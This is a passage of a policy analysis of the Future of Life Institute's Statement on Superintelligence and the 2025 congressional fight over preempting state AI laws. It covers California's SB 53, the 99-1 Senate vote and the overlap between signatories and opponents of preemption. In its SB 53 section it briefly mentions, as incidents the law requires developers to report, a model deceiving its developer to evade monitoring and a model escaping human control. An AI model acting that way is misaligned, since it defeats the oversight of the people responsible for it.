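# FLI's Statement on Superintelligence and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

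## What the statement asks for and what federal preemption would do

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence open letter calls for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Earlier that year, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate struck the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. FLI campaigned against that plan as well. Both efforts drew conservatives and progressives who agree on little else. Whether they form a single movement depends partly on whether wanting superintelligence prohibited gives someone a reason to defend state AI laws.

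### The demand and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it also has "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists the fears behind the statement, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

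The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence more loosely than the letter did, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed at some would meet that definition but not the letter's. The press release's web page now shows the date 27 March 2026, which is not the launch date. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* were both published on 22 October 2025.

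The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how anyone would establish that scientists agree or that the public consents. It mentions neither the states nor preemption. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, told FLI that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement does use the word "prohibition", but Russell has a point, because the two conditions make it work much like an approval requirement in which developers carry the burden of proof.

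### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. A president generally cannot preempt state law without Congress, as LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out when a draft executive order on the subject leaked in November 2025. How much state law is displaced depends on the wording Congress chooses, and in practice it has three quite different options.

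One option is a federal floor, where Congress sets a minimum that every company must meet. States can still require more, so the federal law overrides only state rules weaker than the minimum.

Congress can also write a federal rule that replaces the states' rules. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the example of food labelling, where Congress wrote tough nutrition-label rules that states could enforce but not change. The federal rule can also be weaker than the state rule it replaces. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and within a month of that law taking effect, Congress replaced it with a far weaker federal standard.

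Congress can also forbid state rules and put nothing in their place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 came close to this by barring states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting back federal rules on the same things. The 2025 moratorium is another example. The version that the House passed would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions chiefly for laws that treat AI the same as other technology. A later draft cut the period to five years. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Senator Ted Cruz also revised the Senate version to tie enforcement more closely to BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme of about $42 billion.

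Supporters and critics disagree about whether a bare ban of this kind has precedents. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress removed state and local barriers without creating a new regime. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* accepts that deregulation by preemption can be sensible and also cites the airline and internet-tax laws, but each of those covered a narrow category of state law that legislators already understood. The moratorium seems to have been new in its breadth, since it would have removed nearly all AI-specific state law and "replaced it with nothing". Fu and Phillips-Robins also raise a constitutional problem, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates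 the private actors in it.

### California's SB 53

The clearest example of a law at stake is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, three weeks before FLI launched its statement, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* identifies it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

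California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

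The other duties are mostly about disclosure. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

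SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may let a company satisfy the incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard. It also preempts city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, evidently because the legislature preferred a single rule within California.

### The case for preemption

That preference for one rule is central to the supporters' case. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. A company that sells nationwide would have to track and obey every one that passed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Preemption, Explained* that startups suffer most because they lack the legal teams of their larger rivals.

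Supporters of preemption also point to interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. A model trained in one state serves customers in all of them, so a large state's rules can bind people who never elected its legislature. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* recounts that Vice President J.D. Vance put this in partisan terms, warning that "progressive" states would control AI's future. Supporters also deny that preemption would leave AI outside the law. Frazier and Thierer list the general laws that would remain, including consumer protection, civil rights and product liability.

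Finally, supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wanted to win that race but opposed preemption. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprinted in *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), she argued that the country would not win "if we sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of our people".

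The complaint about a patchwork of state laws was overstated as a description of 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For instance, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers. The worry about startups also doesn't fit SB 53 well, given its $500 million threshold.

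But the same paper concludes that the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of advanced models, because the market is national and the federal government has security expertise that states cannot match. LawAI agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. This makes FLI's two causes harder to combine, because the state laws closest to the subject of superintelligence are also the ones for which a single national rule makes most sense.

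### From a prohibition to the defence of state laws

An argument that joins the two causes can be put in four steps:

1. Nobody should build superintelligence until there is proof of safety and public consent.
2. Congress has set no binding rule that would make developers wait.
3. State laws are the main binding rules on the leading developers.
4. A federal law that blocks the state laws and offers no replacement therefore removes the oversight that exists.

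Anyone who accepts all four should oppose a bare ban on state laws. *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, FLI's November 2025 newsletter, comes close to this reasoning. It warns that under preemption states would lose their ability to tackle "job loss, harm to children, surveillance, discrimination, loss of control, and more". Loss of control, the fear behind the superintelligence letter, is listed fifth, after four more familiar harms. The next item promotes the letter but doesn't explicitly connect it to preemption.

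The second premise was true in 2025 and remained largely true a year later. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), FLI and other groups were still asking Senate leaders for "binding federal standards" on advanced AI. On the third premise, the law firm DLA Piper told clients in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it expected SB 53 to be the country's broadest public transparency law on AI developers. New York became the second state with a frontier law in December 2025. As Frazier and Thierer insist, general law also binds developers, but much of it works by assigning liability after someone has been harmed, which does little to reassure people who worry about extinction.

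SB 53 requires transparency but doesn't prohibit any model. A company could build a superintelligence and still comply, as long as it published its framework, followed it and filed its reports. The only limits the law imposes are ones the company writes for itself. Preempting SB 53 would therefore not set back efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

Federal preemption would remove information that bears on both of the statement's conditions. Scientists can hardly agree that a technology is safe if its makers keep its failures to themselves, and the public cannot meaningfully consent to it. SB 53 only partly meets this need. Incident reports and summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders get an anonymised annual digest of the incidents, starting in 2027.

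A stronger reply is that preemption would also block laws that states have yet to pass. When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, New York's pending bill would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), the final act centres on disclosure, incident reports within 72 hours and a new oversight office, but without preemption the state could later add stricter requirements.

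No state could deliver what the statement asks for. If California banned superintelligence, a developer could train its model in Texas or abroad. An effective prohibition would have to be at least national and probably international. A national one might well override state laws, including those of states that wanted to welcome the industry. Preemption can coexist with tough regulation, as it has for nuclear power. LawAI notes that courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, and Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that the federal regulator that took charge is often criticised for being too strict.

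So a signatory could consistently give up SB 53 in return for a strict federal rule. In 2026 that choice became real. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that one safety group thought too weak. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) then relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would override state laws but let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. That power is much closer to the statement's demand than anything in SB 53, although the statement concerns development rather than release.

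FLI has left some room for such a bargain. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026), Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, objected to preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which suggests that FLI might accept preemption with them. In the September 2026 letter it signed, FLI took a firmer line and asked for a federal floor that states may exceed. A signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence might agree with that position, perhaps because a later administration could weaken the federal rule, but nothing in the statement requires it.

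None of this justifies the 2025 moratorium, because it offered no strict federal rule in exchange for preempting state laws. Its supporters mostly promised that a federal framework would follow. LawAI objects that Congress would then have had less reason to write one, having already given industry what it wanted. The moratorium was also part of a budget bill, and Senate rules keep provisions that are not mainly fiscal out of such bills, so a serious safety standard would have struggled to get in. The four-step argument therefore holds against the moratorium, if only to protect some modest transparency rules and the power to pass stronger ones. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported a new attempt that November, which raised the same question of what Congress would put in place of the state laws.

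| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | A House committee approves the ten-year moratorium | Frazier and Thierer |
| 22 May | The House passes the budget bill that contains it | Frazier and Thierer |
| 1 July | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 | Future of Life Institute |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 | California Legislature |
| 22 October | FLI releases the Statement on Superintelligence | Bloomberg |
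| 19 November | News of a fresh preemption push in Congress | Quinlan |
| 19 November | A draft executive order against state AI laws leaks | LawAI |
| December | President Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws; New York enacts its frontier law | Future of Life Institute |

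## The July 2025 Senate vote and the accounts of those involved

The moratorium lost by 98 votes on 1 July 2025, although a day earlier its supporters had good reason to think it would pass. Steve Bannon, who signed FLI's statement that October, took much of the credit for the reversal. FLI's head of government affairs agreed with him, but others who took part give different accounts.

### From a think tank's proposal to the Blackburn-Cruz deal

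The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" that would hold back new federal AI rules as well as state ones. Under his plan, Congress would have ruled out new licensing schemes and any general-purpose AI regulator, while states kept authority over some of their traditional fields, such as education and insurance. The plan would have obstructed FLI's later demand, which amounts to an approval requirement, more directly than anything Congress voted on, because the versions in Congress restrained only the states.

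Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposed the moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. Some House Republicans wanted a federal standard to go with it. Representative Jay Obernolte had told a conference that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In May the committee endorsed preemption without a federal standard, and Obernolte became one of the provision's main backers.

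The House passed the budget bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium. She then threatened to vote against the whole bill if it came back with the provision, according to *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's hour-by-hour account for the news site The Verge.

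Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had to get the moratorium past the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of reconciliation bills. He did so by making the ban a condition of funding. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that under the text his committee released on 5 June, states that regulated AI could lose their share of $500 million in new BEAD funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, accepted this on 21 June. Jason Van Beek, FLI's head of government affairs and a Senate aide for two decades, told Obsolete that he was shocked.

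Opponents warned that the wording also endangered the existing $42 billion. The parliamentarian reopened the matter on 26 June, and under the revised text a state risked its share of the existing money only if it accepted some of the new money. The pressure would still have fallen hardest on rural Republican states. Obsolete compares Montana and New York, which expected similar BEAD grants. Montana's equalled 22 percent of its state budget, and New York's equalled 0.3 percent.

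Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican critic of the provision. But Axios (2025) reported that she privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions in the same week that she wrote to Majority Leader John Thune opposing it. She and Cruz announced a deal on Sunday 29 June.

| Version | Length | Effect on states | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's proposal, May 2024 | None given | Direct preemption, with limits on federal rules too | Education, insurance, law enforcement |
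| House text, May 2025 | Ten years | Direct ban on enforcing AI laws | Laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Senate text, June 2025 | Ten years | Loss of new BEAD money | "Generally applicable" laws |
| Blackburn-Cruz text, 29 June 2025 | Five years | Loss of new BEAD money | The same, now naming child safety and likeness laws, if they do not burden AI unduly |

The condition in the last row drew criticism within hours. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), an analysis that LawAI published that evening, pointed out that the text protected the named laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, would probably have failed that test because it falls almost entirely on AI companies. The comma before the condition suggests that it applied to every item on the list, though one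 could argue that it applied only to the last, common law.

Supporters of the deal disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argues that the deal merely added examples to a category of law that was already exempt. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, told Reason that the new wording made the laws Blackburn cared about safer. Even if he was right, companies could have sued states to test the wording, which was not what Blackburn had wanted from the deal.

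### Supporters and opponents

The moratorium initially had the backing of the White House and the leaders of both chambers, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly supported it. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) also lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association as supporters. American Edge, a lobbying group funded by Meta, said it was spending seven figures on advertisements.

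The industry was not fully united behind the provision. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that it came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the largest companies wanted it but feared looking greedy if they asked for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the provision as "far too blunt an instrument".

The opponents included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union, children's safety groups and more than 140 civil society organisations that the advocacy group Demand Progress brought together. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said afterwards that it was "easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want".

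State officials carried particular weight with Republican senators, and accounts differ on how many of them wrote to Congress. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that 16 other governors signed the letter from Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. That makes 17, all Republicans, and people who counted 16 were probably leaving out Sanders. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats also count 17 governors, along with 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, in *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which prints extracts from the letters. Nguyen's figure of 37 attorneys general is an outlier and probably wrong.

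### 30 June and 1 July

At about 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with access to Trump's circle, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of Bannon's podcast, War Room. Bannon had assumed Blackburn's deal settled the matter. Davis told him the deal was "actually worse than the original", and the two spent the day urging listeners to contact their senators about an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech.

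Davis's own figure, given to Nguyen, is 9,000 contacts made by 3,000 people. If all the contacts went to the 53 Republican offices in equal numbers, each office received about 170. Staff would have noticed that many, though it is not an overwhelming number.

After Davis went off the air, Bannon told Blackburn that she did not have to compromise. By 2 p.m. lobbyists were hearing that she would try to strike the provision. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already filed an amendment with Ed Markey of Massachusetts to strike it, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

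Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on War Room that Blackburn was out of the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters she was in. She confirmed her withdrawal at 8 p.m. and an hour later filed her own amendment, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, then signed on. Cruz was still hopeful at 10 p.m., telling a reporter, "The night is young."

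Cruz's best remaining hope was a public endorsement from Trump, which would probably have held many Republicans in line. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had privately called the deal "terrific". A rumour spread that Trump would endorse it publicly at 1 a.m., but he did not. Davis says he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. This advice may have helped keep Trump neutral, but Trump also wanted the whole bill finished by 4 July and had little to gain from a quarrel over one clause.

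Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted for it too. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that senators had by then taken at least 45 votes in a record session, and that Blackburn's was the only amendment that had passed. The House accepted the Senate's bill on 3 July and Trump signed it the next day.

### Fifty-two Republican votes where four were enough

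The Democratic caucus held 47 seats. With Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky, the amendment had 50 votes. A tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it, and Vance was unlikely to do so because he had warned about "progressive" states controlling AI. Collins provided the 51st vote. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin might have provided it without her, since The Texas Tribune (2025) had named him among the most ardent opponents of preemption three days earlier, but Nguyen does not count him.

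Fifty-two Republicans voted to strike the provision, 48 more than necessary. Nguyen treats this as a demonstration of the populist right's power over the party. Chilson, who had wanted the moratorium, explained the margin differently. He wrote that Republican leaders, having lost, tried to arrange a 100 to 0 vote to reunite their side before the vote on the whole bill and to signal that the tally was not a real count of support, but Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against striking the provision.

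The circumstances support Chilson's account, though he had a motive to make the defeat look close. The Washington Times (2025) reported that with Paul and Tillis against the whole bill, leaders could lose only one more vote. The bill then passed 51 to 50 on Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. With a margin that narrow, leaders had no reason to make loyal members defend a provision that was already lost.

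Senators' statements before the vote give a better estimate of their real opinions. Besides the five Republicans already named as critics or sponsors, Kevin Cramer, Rick Scott and John Cornyn had expressed doubts. If those eight had been the only Republicans to vote to strike, the amendment would have passed 55 to 45, which is still a defeat for Cruz but far from a consensus.

The lopsided tally helped the winners in practice, even if leaders staged it. Opponents of the moratorium had told Obsolete they feared that Thune would restore it in a "wraparound" amendment, a late package of majority priorities that usually passes on party lines. Such an amendment could easily have reversed a 51 to 49 vote, but using one to reverse a 99 to 1 vote hours later would have been absurd.

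Tillis's vote is weak evidence of his views on AI. He opposed the whole bill and had announced his retirement that weekend, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". Chilson says Tillis had barely been involved in the issue.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the collapse. The lobbyists had been on the losing side, so they were not boasting. Van Beek told her that it "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". His opinion carries some weight because he knew the Senate well and had worked on Thune's 2004 campaign. But he was also part of the winning coalition, and he pointed Nguyen to an episode of War Room rather than anything he had witnessed.

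Bannon's early announcement is better evidence because it shows that he was in touch with Blackburn while other Republicans were still wrong about her position. It doesn't show that he changed her mind, and her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that he did.

*Who really won the moratorium fight?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives more weight to LawAI's analysis, which advocacy groups passed to Senate leaders on Monday. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) likewise reports that groups seized on a loophole that threatened Tennessee's laws. One of those groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), named the ELVIS Act in its statement that Monday. Blackburn told the Senate on Tuesday that there were "problems with the language".

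Blackburn's wording changed between Sunday and Monday in a way that fits both accounts. On Sunday she told Axios (2025) that the deal would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". On Monday night she warned that Big Tech could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". LawAI's warning concerned kids and creators. The claim about conservatives was a populist grievance, and Davis listed the same three groups when he spoke to Nguyen. The change suggests, but doesn't prove, that Blackburn had listened to both camps. The legal analysis probably gave her a reason to leave the deal, and War Room made leaving it politically safe.

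### FLI's part and the arguments opponents used

FLI lobbied against the moratorium and released a video advertisement about it. Van Beek told the Washington Post that a nail salon in the capital "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies". FLI told its subscribers that Mark Brakel, its director of policy, gave a talk in Singapore about the industry's lobbying on preemption. It also told them that its president, Max Tegmark, called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab" after the vote.

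FLI appears to have played a supporting role. ARI also lobbied Congress, and on 26 June it brought Republican state lawmakers before the press (MacKenzie, 2025, *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium*). Transformer credited ARI, LawAI and the youth-led group Encode, but not FLI.

The public argument was also mostly about things other than superintelligence. Van Beek's remark about a nail salon was a complaint about special treatment. Encode, which works on AI safety, warned of deepfake pornography and scams, and ARI's spokesman talked about jobs and online safety. The Commerce Committee's Democrats compiled two lists of ten objections each, the first titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. None of the twenty objections mentions extinction or loss of control. Amodei came closest, writing that AI could change the world within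 two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". The staff who chose the extracts may have preferred everyday harms, but they quoted safety groups as well as governors and attorneys general.

Republican senators had similar priorities. Blackburn spoke of children and musicians, Paul objected to federal overreach, and Hawley disliked favours for large technology companies. Thierer, whose side lost, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had been the deciding factor.

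A few people on the right did raise larger fears about AI. Greene refused to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the Terminator films. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit in Texas, planned advertisements for conservative viewers about AI "going rogue". Salon (2025) reported in mid-June that Bannon had told his audience that AI would be the most radical transformation in human history and that "the most irresponsible people" were building it. His alarm about advanced AI therefore predates FLI's statement by at least four months. But when he and Davis urged listeners to make calls on 30 June, their message was about an amnesty for Big Tech.

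Transformer concluded that the vote was a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety, and bet that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Blackburn's conduct supports the bet. On Sunday she was willing to accept five years without state rules on catastrophic risk if the laws on children and musicians survived. A narrower moratorium might also have split the Democrats. All 47 senators in their caucus opposed the ban on nearly every state AI law, but Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had opposed SB 1047.

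## Who signed and who opposed preemption: lists, letters and polls

FLI released its statement 16 weeks after the July vote, so the statement cannot have caused the moratorium's defeat. However, FLI could have recruited signatories among people it met while lobbying against the moratorium. The new preemption push in November 2025 allows a better comparison, because by then the statement was a month old and opponents of preemption were again signing letters and giving interviews.

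### People who did both

At least four people signed the statement and publicly opposed preemption. Hardin named Steve Bannon among the first signatories in FLI's press release. On 19 November Bannon told his War Room audience that Republicans were trying to slip preemption into the annual defence bill, the NDAA, "in the dark of night". NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported his remarks and also quoted Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group. Beall signed the statement and supplied a comment for the press release.

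The other two are Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Both signed Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a 2 December letter about whistleblowers in AI companies. Russell appears in FLI's press release. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi quotes Kokotajlo as saying that he signed the statement because it was "basically common sense".

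Beall used different arguments for the two causes. In FLI's press release he warned that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris", but he told NBC News that Americans feared AI would "erode our liberties and privacy". Bannon complained that people who want a licence "to do nails" on Capitol Hill face more regulation than AI companies do. FLI's Jason Van Beek had made much the same comparison during the first fight. The two men may have shared a talking point, but the comparison is obvious enough that each could have thought of it alone.

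The table compares the best-known names. Its last column covers *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles that FLI helped organise and released in March 2026. "Not named" means FLI did not publicise the person as a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence. FLI has counted 134,015 signatures on the statement, so some of these people could have signed without publicity.

| Person | Signed the statement | Opposed preemption | Endorsed the Declaration |
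|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark Beall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glenn Beck, conservative broadcaster | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Joe Allen, Humans First | Not named | Unclear | Yes |
| Lawrence Lessig, Harvard law professor | Not named | Yes | Yes |
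| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | Not named | Through his organisation | Yes |
| Brad Carson, ARI | Not named | Through his organisation | No |
| Mike Davis | Not named | Yes, in July | No |
| Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley | Not named | Yes, in July | No |
| Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene | Not named | Yes | No |
| Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida | Not named | Yes | No |
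| Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey | Not named | Yes | No |

The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) treated the support of figures such as Bannon as a possible sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right, and mentioned Beck alongside him. Only Bannon's position on preemption is clear. NBC News does not include Beck in its account of the opposition. Beck later endorsed the Declaration, which says AI companies "should not be exempted from regulatory oversight", but someone who wanted a strict federal standard in place of state laws could also have endorsed that, so his endorsement is not enough to count him as an opponent of preemption.

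The two groups overlap least among elected politicians. In its October newsletter, FLI counted seven former members of Congress among the signatories, and thezvi's list of the most prominent names includes one of them, the New York Democrat Joe Crowley. Carson once represented Oklahoma in the House, so he could be another. Thezvi also lists a comment by Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic representative from Virginia, among those by signers. But Beyer refers to dangers "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds more like an outsider praising the signatories than like one of them.

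A missing signature does not imply disagreement. Senator Sanders's office later announced that he was introducing a bill to immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". The bill goes further than the statement. According to Hardin, DeSantis directed Florida agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI, although the project concerned harmful AI companion apps, not superintelligence.

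The two campaigns also shared opponents. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* recounts that David Sacks accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" about AI risks a week before the statement came out. In November, Sacks was among the most prominent supporters of preemption. Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told NBC News that a coalition was forming "in the reaction to the NDAA and executive order pre-emption push". On his account, the coalition was a response to what Republican leaders and the White House were attempting, and had little to do with the statement.

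### The letters of November and December 2025

More than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders dated 19 November. The signatories include the Service Employees International Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Greenpeace USA and groups of bereaved parents, as well as the AI safety groups Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI.

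FLI and ARI did not sign the letter, and neither did ControlAI or PauseAI, two groups that campaign against building superintelligence. FLI was running its own campaign against preemption that month, and the largest joint letter of the autumn was not an FLI project. Its contents reflect that. The letter deals mostly with automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care, chatbots that harm children, and deepfakes. It briefly raises cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons as "large-scale threats", but contains nothing about superintelligence or loss of control.

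State lawmakers sent their own letter on 24 November, which ARI publicised. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives 290 in its headline, but its party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280. FLI's newsletter gave "over 260", which may refer to the similar letter that 260 state lawmakers had sent before the July vote.

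More than a third of the 280 were Republicans, so this letter is better evidence of bipartisan opposition than the Demand Progress letter, which has few conservative signatories. It is weaker evidence of concern about AI, because state legislators have an interest in keeping their power to legislate on any subject. The passage ARI quoted was about young people online, scams against the elderly, and new challenges for workers and creators.

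The whistleblower letter of 2 December comes closest to joining the two causes. Ten organisations and seven individuals signed it. They pointed out that California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a specific law, and that preemption would remove this protection. They listed "loss of control" and "power grabs" among the dangers that insiders might need to report.

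The signatories also supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but they refused to accept preemption in exchange, a trade that Congress might have offered. Preemption would have eliminated laws whose violations the bill gave employees the right to report. Protecting insiders also serves the statement's condition of scientific consensus, a connection that Russell and Kokotajlo presumably saw. But the letter doesn't mention superintelligence, and Russell and Kokotajlo are a very small part of either campaign.

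### How FLI presented the two causes to its subscribers

FLI itself linked the causes gradually. In its October newsletter, it asked who would have predicted that Bannon and Rice would sign the same open letter. It then turned from superintelligence to AI regulation in general, citing a poll in which nearly 70 percent of voters, and 70 percent of Republicans, thought oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important. Below the poll, it quoted a passage that begins "A political realignment is happening right before our eyes" and describes a bipartisan coalition to "rein in Big Tech's unchecked power".

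This interpretation read a lot into the signatures. People can sign a letter against superintelligence without holding any particular view about the market power of technology companies, and several signatories had made their fortunes in the industry. The same issue included a separate item praising SB 53 but did not mention preemption.

A month later, preemption was the leading item. The Future of Life Institute described opposition stretching "from Ron DeSantis to Bernie Sanders" and gave US readers a form for contacting their representative. It also quoted a TIME article by FLI's Michael Kleinman, who argued that exempting AI companies from the safety standards that other industries must meet was "nothing less than corporate welfare". In the next item, FLI announced that the statement had passed 120,000 signatures and asked readers to add theirs.

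FLI was therefore using one mailing list, with more than 65,000 subscribers, to recruit for both campaigns. This is solid evidence that the campaigns shared an organiser, but we can infer much less from it about the people being recruited. The number of signatures almost doubled between the October and November issues, but FLI did not say how many readers also wrote to Congress.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

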